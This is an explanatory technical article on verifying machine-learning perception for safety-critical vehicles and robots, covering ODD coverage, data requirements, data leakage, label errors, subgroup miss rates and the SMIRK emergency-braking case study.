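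*RBT4DNN* (2025), which proposes a way to test neural networks against requirements, points out that this is already an obligation for critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this obligation to AI in road vehicles. According to Hawkins, each refined requirement on the AI system must trace to a safety requirement from the wider vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. Requirements on the datasets must trace to those on the AI system. If the model meets a requirement for only part of its inputs, its developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then restrict where the vehicle drives or add another sensor.

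In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Maffey (2026) observes that model developers often do not receive the system's context and requirements, because organisations do not treat the model as a software component. A developer who does not know about the 80 metres in SR1 will naturally optimise the average score on whatever test set is available.

Information also has to flow from the data back to the requirements. An interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, summarised in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), found that analysts need to consider label quality, available data and achievable performance before they commit to a requirement. Kurzidem and colleagues think it is impossible to derive definitive performance requirements for a model at the start. They refine the requirements repeatedly and renegotiate them when no technical remedy exists. This is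 realistic, but it can tempt developers to lower the requirement until the model passes. If the recall required by SR1 is lowered from 95% to 90%, the record should show what changed in the car to make that safe, such as a lower top speed, and who accepted it.

No particular weights in the trained network implement SR1, so even a complete record cannot trace the requirement to them. The trace goes from the requirement to the training data and then to the tests of the finished model.

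When a detector misses kneeling people, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct, so they improve the training data and retrain the network. Retraining may change any of the weights, so the new version could be worse at recognising standing people, and the team has to repeat all the tests. In an ordinary program, a programmer who corrects one function can often use the trace to show which tests the change does not affect.

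A reviewer of ordinary software can also look for code that serves no requirement and have it removed. Nobody can search a network's weights this way for unintended behaviour, such as recognising workers mainly by their yellow vests. ISO/PAS 8800 requires verification to provide confidence that the system has no unintended functionality. For a trained detector, that confidence has to come from the choice of data and from tests designed to expose such behaviour, for example with pictures of workers without vests.

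## How is the operating environment defined, and what data must represent it?

Under MLR2, the robustness requirement in the stop-sign example, the detector must keep its score across stated ranges of weather, light and damage. To test this, a team needs images from those ranges. Planning that image set requires a list of conditions, which comes from the operational design domain (ODD).

An operational design domain (ODD) often begins as a sentence, such as "public roads in Britain, by day and night". Hawkins structures it with ISO 34503, a standard for specifying where automated vehicles may operate, and divides the detector's inputs into two parts. The semantic part covers what the camera may capture, such as a wet road or a bent sign. The syntactic part covers the format of the images the network receives, such as their size and resolution. Engineers add to both parts as they learn which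 features change the detector's output.

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose six features:

| Feature | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

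Each image has one value for each feature, so the table describes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 different conditions. Some may never occur, but a team that wanted a few hundred images of each would still need several hundred thousand images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, a 2023 paper that writes an ODD in the same way, points out that the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of features.

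### Covering pairs of values

Software testers faced this problem long before machine learning, and one of their solutions is pairwise coverage. It requires every pair of values from two different features to appear together in at least one test condition. The remaining features can take any value.

The six features have 183 such pairs of values, and each condition contains 15 of them. Covering every pair takes at least 16 conditions, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs and each condition can contain only one of those. A standard mathematical construction covers all 183 pairs in 25 conditions, so the team can replace the 1,728 conditions with 16 to 25.

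*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset D for combinations of t values as

coverage = (t-value combinations that appear in D) ÷ (t-value combinations that are possible).

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example with three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which make 21 possible pairs of conditions. One image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain together cover 6 of these pairs. A third image, of a curvy mud road under cloud, raises the total to 9. Someone must tag every image with its conditions to calculate this coverage. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which describes how to design a driving dataset, considers taking the weather from an online archive and the road type from a public map, but warns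 that these sources may be less accurate than information from the recordings.

Pairwise coverage ensures that every combination of values for any two features appears in at least one test condition. If the detector fails whenever heavy rain and low glare occur together, at least one test condition will include both. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) applies pairwise coverage to neural object detectors and cites studies of real software in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of failures.

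That figure supports pairwise testing less than it seems to, because it includes combinations of three and four inputs, which a pairwise list can omit. The six features have 847 combinations of three values, and 25 conditions can contain at most 500 of them, leaving out at least 347. A sign half hidden by a branch, in fog and darkness, may well be among those left out, and Paterson and colleagues' experts identify this kind of mixture as hard for human drivers. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 64 conditions.

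The figure also comes from ordinary programs, which usually fail every time they receive the faulty combination. A detector may fail on only 30% of the images in a condition, so testing one image per condition proves little. A pair counts as covered whether the dataset has one image of it or a thousand.

A team has to check both the amount of data and the combinations of parameters it covers within the operational design domain (ODD). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) does this in two steps for simulated near-collisions between aircraft, following objectives from the European aviation safety agency EASA. The first step checks whether the data reflect the distribution and density of the ODD's parameters, and the second checks whether the combinations are complete. The distribution check comes first because recording more data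 to fill a gap changes the mix of combinations, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check.

### Full coverage of an incomplete list

The table of features has no entry for snow, so a dataset could contain all 1,728 conditions and score 100% without including any snowy images. If the team then added snow as a seventh feature with the values none, light and heavy, the number of conditions would rise to 5,184. The same dataset would cover 33% of them, and its pairwise coverage would fall from 100% to 83%, although neither the images nor the detector's performance in snow would have changed.

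The central difficulty with coverage as safety evidence is that it is measured against a list of features somebody chose, and a shorter list is easier to cover. A warehouse team that lists lighting, distance and clothing but forgets posture can report full coverage even if its data has no picture of anyone kneeling. How each value is defined also matters. "High" rain could mean a steady downpour or a cloudburst, and a team with data from only the downpour can still count high rain as covered.

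The safety case therefore needs to show why the listed features are sufficient. Paterson and colleagues ask for this justification, but they say that how to assure an ODD's completeness is still being researched. Hawkins suggests finding influential features through simulation, altered images or laboratory studies. These methods can show whether a suspected feature, such as glare, matters. They cannot test a feature that nobody has thought of, so unlisted conditions need their own safeguards once the robot is in use.

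Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described sorting camera data by the categories in the operational design domain (ODD) to see what was missing. One gave animals as an example of data that the ODD requires but that is difficult to collect. A team with too few such images can collect more, narrow the ODD, or generate synthetic ones.

### When the camera is worn or dirty

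The six features mostly describe the scene, but the camera also changes as its lens gets scratched and its mounting loosens. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to derive requirements from this kind of wear.

One method sorts 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera into five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use, environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three states. For example, dirt on the lens is either present or absent, while an obstruction is absent, low or high. Each group has a situation coverage grid, which lists every combination of its factors' states except those that contradict expert knowledge of which factors occur together. Each row of the grid becomes part of a requirement.

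Their example builds on the pedestrian detector of Gauerhof and colleagues, which must identify people on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Shahbeigi and colleagues add that the detector must do so under all the conditions in a stated row of the grid. The first row describes an undamaged camera, and a later one a lens with light scratches. The requirement therefore specifies both the performance and the degradation under which it must hold, so a good result with an undamaged camera can no longer offset a bad one with a scratched lens, as it could in MLR2's average. If the detector fails on one row, the team can tell the car's designers which condition to avoid or detect.

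The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, 252 in total. They are this small because each grid combines factors only within its own group. Scratches are in the use group and low light is in the environment group, so no row contains a scratched lens at night, even though that combination is an obvious concern. Combining the five grids would give about 80.6 million rows. A pairwise list across all 22 factors would include the scratched lens at night and still have fewer than 252 rows.

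The states also need better definitions. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest calling scratches "low" if perception can tolerate them and "high" if they impair object detection. It is then nearly contradictory to require reliable pedestrian detection through "high" scratches, since they impair detection by definition. A physical measure, such as the share of the lens that is scratched, would avoid this problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues also exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these do not alter the content of an image. A requirement per encounter must account for these factors, since the warehouse vehicle has half as many chances to detect a person if its camera drops half its frames.

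The proposal is a position paper with illustrative expert judgements and no experiments on a detector. It leaves the question of which rows to test first for later work.

### Five requirements on the data

With the conditions listed, the third stage of AMLAS asks whether the images represent them. It does so through four properties. Relevance means that the data resemble what the robot will meet, through the camera it will use. Completeness means that the listed features all appear in the data, for every class. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the images, and balance concerns the number of samples of each class. Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements (DR) for the stop-sign example:

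- **DR1 (relevance):** the images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
- **DR2 (relevance):** all road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads.
- **DR3 (accuracy):** each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- **DR4 (balance):** there is an equal number of samples of each sign in the Highway Code.
- **DR5 (completeness):** the samples represent each viable combination of the six features.

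The example is useful because its developers admit that the available images meet none of these requirements perfectly. The images came from a different camera, but the developers argue, in support of DR1, that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. Hawkins adds that "representative" also covers the camera's position on the vehicle, which matching the resolution does not address. *Towards Safer Cities* warns that detectors trained on images from passenger cars can work less well elsewhere because the viewpoint changes. The warehouse team would have the same problem if it trained its model on photographs taken at eye level and then mounted the camera at knee height.

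The pictures also come from Germany. To satisfy DR2, the developers remove images of signs that do not apply in the UK, but this cannot add British signs that Germany lacks. Most signs in the remaining images also stand on the right of the road, whereas a British driver sees most of them on the left. The dataset would still satisfy DR2 as worded, because DR2 concerns only which signs appear.

For DR4, the developers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit images. This makes the class counts more even, but the detector can no longer distinguish a deer warning from a cattle warning. That may be harmless if the car slows down for both, but merging "stop" with "give way" would not be. The safety case should therefore justify each merger by what the vehicle does in response.

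DR5 is the most demanding requirement. Hawkins reports a dataset of about 52,000 images in 43 classes. Covering 1,728 conditions for each class would take at least 74,304 images, so the dataset could satisfy DR5 for every class only if nearly a third of the combinations were impossible. The developers tag each sample with its values, check the distribution and find too few images with heavy rain. This checks the values individually and does not show that the dataset contains the required combinations.

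They fill the gap with synthetic images. According to Hawkins, simple mathematical models add the fog, generative AI adds glare and rain, and a random sample of the results is checked for relevance and accuracy. This is a sensible way to get rare conditions into the training data, but it gives weaker evidence about performance in real rain. Heavy rain also brings spray, drops on the lens and wet reflections, which a generator that draws only streaks will leave out. Paterson and colleagues allow synthetic images in the verification data too, where real ones are unobtainable. If the same generator made the rain for training and verification, a good score may only show that the detector copes with that generator's rain. The team should therefore report results on real and synthetic images separately.

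### Keeping test images out of training

AMLAS divides the images into development, internal test and verification data. The developers train and adjust models on the development data, compare the resulting candidates on the internal test data, and may then train again. The verification data, which people outside the development team have collected, is used only once the developers consider a model fit for release.

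The internal test cannot replace the verification data, because the developers use it to choose between candidate models. Suppose they train 20 candidates that each find 93% of stop signs, and test each on 400 signs. Chance alone moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will probably score about 95% and appear to meet SR1. The effect is smaller if the candidates tend to miss the same signs, but the winner's score is still too high on average. The verification data become unreliable in the same way if the developers repeatedly use them to correct the model.

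The verification data need not be balanced or complete, and they deliberately overrepresent difficult cases, such as features at the ends of their ranges. They test the detector severely, but the miss rate measured on them does not estimate how often the car will miss a sign in ordinary driving.

Training and test data can overlap even when they are stored in separate folders, a problem called data leakage. Video frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The detector can then score well by memorizing the background. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leakage in most of the image collections it examined, both within and between them.

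Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, using 6,285 Volvo Cars images in seven sequences from different places. They trained a detector on five sequences and tested it on the other two, where it scored an mAP of 0.486. They then copied test images into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. On the same test images, the score rose to 0.595 when a tenth of them had been copied and to 0.835 when all of them had. These were exact copies, so near-duplicates would probably have a smaller effect.

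Babu and colleagues also split KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, by image number. Image-comparison software found about 27,000 nearly identical pairs of training and test images, against 47 in the Volvo split. The detector scored 0.852, and deliberately leaking more images hardly improved the score. Babu and colleagues take this as a sign that the split had already leaked. But a score that high also has less room to rise, so the near-identical pairs are better evidence of leakage.

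The stop-sign dataset may have the same risk. Hawkins does not name it, but it has the same number of classes and almost the same size as a public German collection described in *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023). That collection's training images are grouped into tracks, each containing 30 pictures of one physical sign. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If a team drew that 20% at random from such tracks, each test image would have on average 23 near-copies in the development data.

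The remedy is to split training and test data by a unit larger than a frame, such as a physical object or a scene. The DFG traffic-sign dataset, described in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019), keeps all images of the same physical sign in the same set. Synthetic copies of an image also need to stay with the original, as they do in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Splitting a recording into earlier and later parts is not enough. In *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026), which concerns a different vision task, holding out whole scenes lowered the score by 1.49 decibels compared with a random split, while splitting by time lowered it by only 0.37 decibels.

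Which data to hold out from training depends on what will be new to the robot. If the vehicle will work in only one warehouse, the test data can show the same aisles as the training data, but it needs to include people, clothing and loads that were absent from training. If the maker plans to sell the vehicle to other warehouses, it has to hold out entire sites.

### Errors in the labels

Annotators miss some objects in test images. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several annotators recheck the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Under their default rules, 228 pedestrians had no label and 156 had a badly placed one. The number of missing pedestrians depends heavily on the rules. It rises to 683 if the count includes tiny and doubtful figures, and regions that KITTI's makers chose not to label.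 It falls to 42 if the count includes only clear figures at least 40 pixels tall outside those regions.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, extends the check to four other datasets. Reviewers found that the original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, where the figure again includes regions left unlabelled on purpose. For objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly agreed on, the number of missing labels was between 2.4% and 7.3% of the number of original labels. SR1 allows the detector to miss 5% of frames, so label errors can be as large as the entire allowance.

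Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 people are visible in the test images and the annotators label 900 of them. The detector finds 855 of the 900, so the report gives a miss rate of 5%. The other 100 people are mostly small or half hidden, and the detector finds only 50 of them. It has missed 95 people out of 1,000, or 9.5%. In general,

true miss rate = (1 − u) × m + u × k,

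where u is the share of people without a label, m is the miss rate on labelled people and k is the miss rate on unlabelled ones. With u at 10% and m at 5%, the true rate could lie anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. People who are hard for annotators to see are often hard for the detector too, so the upper part of that range is more likely than the lower. The test also counts the 50 unlabelled people whom the detector did find as false alarms.

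Misplaced labels raise the measured miss rate. If the detector puts its box correctly around a person but the label is half a metre to the side, the test records the correct detection as both a miss and a false alarm.

A detector's score can change greatly when the labels change. In the 2026 study, a YOLOv8 detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored an mAP of 74.7% on those labels but 26.7% on the new ones, largely because the new labels include objects that KITTI's makers had told annotators to ignore. On COCO, the same type of detector fell only from 51.7% to 47.8%. The ranking of detectors also changed on KITTI, where Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, went from far behind the three detectors trained on the original labels to well ahead of them, although Penquitt and colleagues report that the ranking stayed largely stable.

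DR3 would not catch the most common of these errors, a sign with no box. It requires each box to contain the whole sign, and the developers check it by sampling existing boxes, so only a review of whole images can reveal a missing one. Software can help by flagging confident detections that have no label, but in the 2025 study such methods missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because they can only flag what a detector has found.

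Careful labelling by people works much better. A check of 200 images suggested that the procedure in the 2025 study left only about 0.5% of pedestrians unlabelled. It took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box, so 10,000 boxes would take about 640 hours. Few teams could spend that long on all their training images, but it is reasonable for the verification data, because the claimed miss rate depends on it.

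## How is the model tested, on its own and inside the robot?

Once a team has requirements and a labelled set of verification images, it can test the model. Testing usually moves through four levels, each closer to real use and more expensive than the one before.

| Level | Set-up | What it adds to the level before |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | The model alone, run on labelled pictures | How often the model misses people or raises false alarms, and for which people |
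| Simulated robot | The model drives a virtual robot | Whether detections come early enough, and whether the rest of the software turns them into a stop |
| Physical robot on a test track or in a cell | Real camera, computer and brakes, with dummies or staged encounters | Effects of blur, vibration, slow hardware and worn brakes |
| Supervised operation | Normal work at a real site, with a person ready to intervene | Situations nobody staged, and how staff behave around the robot |

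Stored images stay the same regardless of the model's output, but in a simulation the robot brakes or keeps going in response, so each output affects what the camera captures next. Engineers call this closed-loop testing. The higher levels also cover far fewer encounters, because on a test track somebody has to place a dummy, drive the vehicle at it and reset everything. Most error rates therefore come from stored images, and engineers use the other levels to check whether those rates predict the robot's behaviour well.

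### SMIRK and its requirements

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested a detector at the first two levels and published the code, the images and a complete safety case covering all six AMLAS stages. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that stops a car for pedestrians. It exists only in an industry-grade driving simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the software, forbids its use in real vehicles on the project page, titled *SMIRK*.

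The team kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as it could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full power only if the object passes every check.

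The hazard analysis found two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which means braking for something that isn't a person. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can do nothing about an unwanted emergency stop. This helps to justify limits that are much stricter on false alarms than on misses:

- The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
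- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- False positives must not exceed 0.1% per image within 80 metres, or one in 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and process at least ten frames per second.

The driverless warehouse vehicle could not adopt these limits, because it has no driver to brake after a miss.

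Most of the numbers came from earlier publications. The team adapted the requirements that Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for a detector at pedestrian crossings, took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and used another paper as the basis for the limits on misses and false positives. It checked that the 93% was workable for SMIRK and compared the four-second trigger with braking distances. But it did not derive the miss rate from a tolerable number of collisions. A detector that passes has therefore met plausible thresholds, but the team has not shown that those thresholds correspond to an acceptable risk.

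### Training and independent verification

The images come from the simulator. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, crossing the road from either side or walking along it, at various speeds, angles and distances. Five shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) represent everything that is not a person.

The team split the data by figure, which avoids the leakage that random splits of video cause. The detector trained on two men and a woman. The internal test data showed a different man and woman, and the verification data showed a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Of the five solids, only the cylinder appeared in training, so the other four were new to the detector in testing.

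According to the development log that AMLAS requires at the model learning stage, the team trained from scratch the smallest practical version of YOLOv5, which has about 7.5 million weights. By default, the training software picks the best model using a score that is 90% based on average precision across ten overlap limits, from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.95, which favours very tight boxes. The team instead used average precision at an IoU of 0.5 alone, because a simpler measure is easier to explain in a safety case. It then set the score threshold at 0.448 so that false positives on images held back from training stayed within the limit.

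One company led SMIRK's development, and engineers from another ran the independent verification on 208,884 images. Paterson and colleagues expect this kind of independence, and they also expect the safety case to show that the test platform represents the one the model will run on well enough.

### The check for unfamiliar objects

The second network in SMIRK is an autoencoder. It compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Training makes it good at rebuilding images like those in the training data, so a poor result suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The measure is the mean squared error over all n values in the image,

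error = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where x is the original and x′ the rebuilt version. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake for it.

The team first gave the autoencoder whole frames, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. The final version crops the frame to the area around the detected object and stretches it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The autoencoder worked badly at close range, where the team had few training images, so SMIRK switches it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it rejects it in all later frames.

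These are the results on the verification data, first for the detector alone and then with the check switched on:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

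The percentages in the first row are calculated over all images, including those with nobody in them. Of the images that contain a pedestrian, the detector with the check finds 98.0%.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but that depends on which version of the five-frame rule is used. The written rule allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, whereas the test allowed them in up to 3%. Under the written rule, neither configuration meets all the requirements, because the detector alone raises too many false alarms and the detector with the check has too many sequences with repeated misses. On the internal test data, the version with the check met the written rule, with repeated misses in 0.24% of sequences. The failure appeared only with the new figures in the verification data, which is a good reason to keep such data from the developers.

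### Where the misses fall

The check multiplied the misses within 50 metres by about 18, from 165 to 2,927. The results by slice show whom it affected. A slice is a part of the test data that shares some feature, such as children or people close to the car, and testers calculate a separate score for each. These miss rates, worked out from the published counts, cover all distances:

| Slice | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check |
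|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Boy | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Person touching the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Everyone | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |

Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The detector recognised him better than it recognised anyone else, but the autoencoder then rejected him, perhaps because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. In a warehouse, where most people wear work clothes, such a check would mainly stop the vehicle from braking for staff. The vehicle would be safer if it slowed down for unfamiliar objects.

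Almost all of the detector's other misses are of the boy, and most of those occur when he is more than 80 metres away and covers few pixels. The system misses him in 24% of images beyond that distance, where the requirements do not apply, and in 0.6% of images within it.

More seriously, the system misses more than a fifth of people at the edge of the picture, who are entering or leaving the camera's view. That is about three times the 7% allowed for pedestrians within 50 metres. The system still meets the requirement because it covers all nearby pedestrians together, and only about 1% of their images show someone at the edge. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour, which AMLAS requires, so that designers of other vehicle systems can allow for it.

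### Why an average hides a weak group

A detector can miss people in a small group much more often than others without greatly changing its overall miss rate, just as MLR2's average could hide poor results on a few foggy images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled 20,115 pedestrians in real street images by apparent age, only 591 of them as children, and ran eight detectors on the images. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children.

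One of the best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.12% of adults and 26.57% of children. Weighted by the size of each group, its overall miss rate is

0.9706 × 5.12% + 0.0294 × 26.57% = 5.75%.

This detector would pass a 7% limit on the whole set while missing more than a quarter of the children. Li and colleagues suggest that children's smaller boxes explain much of the difference. An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that the 24 best methods it tested all missed children more often than adults. It suggests that scarce training examples of children also contribute, as do children's more varied movements, such as running, playing and bending down to pick things up.

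Slicing by one feature at a time can still hide a problem that appears only when features are combined. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men overall. By day, the average miss rate was 17.3% for women and 17.2% for men, but at night it was 36.6% for women and 33.2% for men, and six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to posture, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, and records which are hidden, so software can sort people into slices without further labelling by hand. For example, the software classes someone as standing with legs together if both knees are nearly straight and the legs are close to parallel.

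At a score threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors in this study missed 22.5% of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with bent knees or legs apart. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as someone crossing a vehicle's path usually is, than for people seen from behind. When a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for a part of the head. The researchers compared one joint at a time, so part of the effect of a hidden ankle may come from people who were almost completely hidden. The differences in miss rate between postures remained when they repeated the analysis with only people who appeared larger in the images.

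A person standing still behind a loaded pallet combines two of these weaknesses. The warehouse team should have a separate test slice for that case, with its own limit on misses. The slice also needs enough encounters, because a miss rate measured on a few dozen people could be far from the true rate.

### Putting the detector in a simulated car

For the closed-loop tests, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting position, distance from the car, walking speed and direction, as well as the pedestrian figure used and the car's speed. These six factors give 2,430 combinations, which a pairwise tool reduced to 25 scenarios. Another 13 scenarios put a solid object in the car's path. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical setting.

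The 25 scenarios cannot provide the complete pairwise coverage that the paper reports, because six figures and five directions form 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one pair. The published list includes 21 of the pairs, and only one figure, the woman in business clothes, moves straight towards the car.

In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK recognised the person in the first possible frame and began to brake, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the woman in business clothes ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it approached at 16 metres per second, and it hit her at 15.99 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for a solid object.

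The detector would have scored perfectly in a test on stored images in both cases. In the second collision, the car and runner closed the gap at 19 metres per second, so they met after about one second. No detector could have prevented the collision, because the scenario began with too little room to stop. A second of hard braking should still have slowed the car by several metres per second, but it barely slowed. The log records immediate detection, so the cause probably lies after that step, for example in how quickly the simulated brakes build up force.

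The two runs that ended in collisions also count as passes, because SMIRK's top-level requirement is to begin emergency braking when a collision is imminent, and it did so in both. Under the warehouse vehicle's requirement, which is to stop before touching anyone, both runs would have failed.

Stored-image tests can also make a detector look worse than it is. In one of SMIRK's false positives, the detector drew a box around a real pedestrian, but the box's IoU with the correct one was only 0.3. The correct box was taller, probably because of a single pixel below the person's arm. If that pedestrian had been in the car's path, braking would have been the right response. Many of the false positives in the verification data were distant children with poorly fitting boxes, so the false-positive rate in the table does not measure how often ghost braking would occur.

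SMIRK is one system with 25 pedestrian scenarios, which is too little evidence to estimate how often tests of the model alone disagree with tests of the whole system. But the examples show that an error in one kind of test may not be an error in the other. Borg and colleagues also cite Haq and colleagues, who found that tests of the model alone cannot detect many safety violations.

### From simulation to a physical robot

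SMIRK's simulated scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds, and objects appear only if a script adds them. The false-positive rate of 0.015% was therefore measured in scenes where the only distractions were five geometric solids, whereas a real country road has signposts, animals, bins and shadows. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question which non-pedestrians a simulated dataset must contain.

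The simulated radar in SMIRK is also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all solids. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Judging whether a simulated radar echo is realistic takes a sensor expert, unlike judging whether a simulated pedestrian looks right.

The computer may change too, which is one reason AMLAS ends with a deployment stage. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector developed with the software library TensorFlow and deployed with a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite. The conversion stores the weights at lower precision, which can make the detector less accurate, so the team must run the verification tests again on the deployment hardware.

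SMIRK took 22 milliseconds to process a typical image and at most 51.6, well within the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames per second. These times were measured in simulation, and the test would need to be repeated on a car's computer. Borg and colleagues add that a real vehicle would need a programming language other than the Python they used, so much of the code would have to be rewritten.

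Physical tests are most informative when they repeat scenarios from the simulation. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second was expected to stop in 2.4 metres. If a loaded vehicle brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, it needs

2 × 0.2 + 2² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 2.9 metres.

With a detection range of 6 metres, the detector then has about 15 frames to find a stationary person, compared with 18 in the simulation, so the same detector must meet a stricter requirement.

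Engineers on a space robotics project found a similar mismatch. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes their robot arm, which was designed to grasp debris in orbit. They wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as collision avoidance and grip force, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Limitations of the real hardware affected some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation. The summary does not give the number of requirements affected or the size of the differences.

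The engineers also injected faults, and their monitoring software detected them. Teams can do the same on a test track by covering part of the camera lens or dropping frames, which is safer than waiting for these faults to occur near people.

### Supervised operation

Testers can stage only the encounters they think of, so they can also test the detector around people who are not acting, who take short cuts, wear new jackets and leave ladders in the aisle. In supervised operation, the robot does its normal work while a trained person stands ready to stop it. Alternatively, the detector can run and record its output without controlling anything. The new hazards of the prostate-cancer system described earlier were also discovered while it was in use.

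Misses are harder to count here than on labelled images, because the robot keeps no record of a person it did not detect. The team needs an independent record, such as data from a second sensor or video that somebody reviews later. When the supervisor intervenes, for example by stopping the vehicle three metres from a worker, the team also cannot observe whether it would have stopped by itself. They can estimate this by replaying the recording through the detector, but that is again a simulation.

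### What evidence robot projects produce

The debris-grasping arm is one of 11 case studies that Farrell and colleagues compare. The projects range from a drone that inspects mines to a hospital triage assistant, and they were discussed at a research workshop in June 2024. Most rely on models and simulation. According to the comparison, eight projects use simulation and four use physical or laboratory tests.

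The comparison describes machine learning as "not central" in eight of the 11 projects, including all four with physical or laboratory tests. The two that most clearly rely on learned or camera-based perception are an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and a drone that fights fires on buildings. For the underwater vehicle, the comparison lists mathematical checks of the neural network, analysis of the whole control loop, simulation and monitoring during operation. For the drone, it lists simulation, automatically generated tests and checks that the drone behaves as its design model predicts.

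The workshop brought together specialists in formal methods and autonomous agents, so the selection probably favours mathematical techniques over field trials. Some projects may have run physical tests that the summary leaves out. The comparison lists kinds of evidence but no error rates, so readers can't use it to judge whether any of these robots is safe enough.

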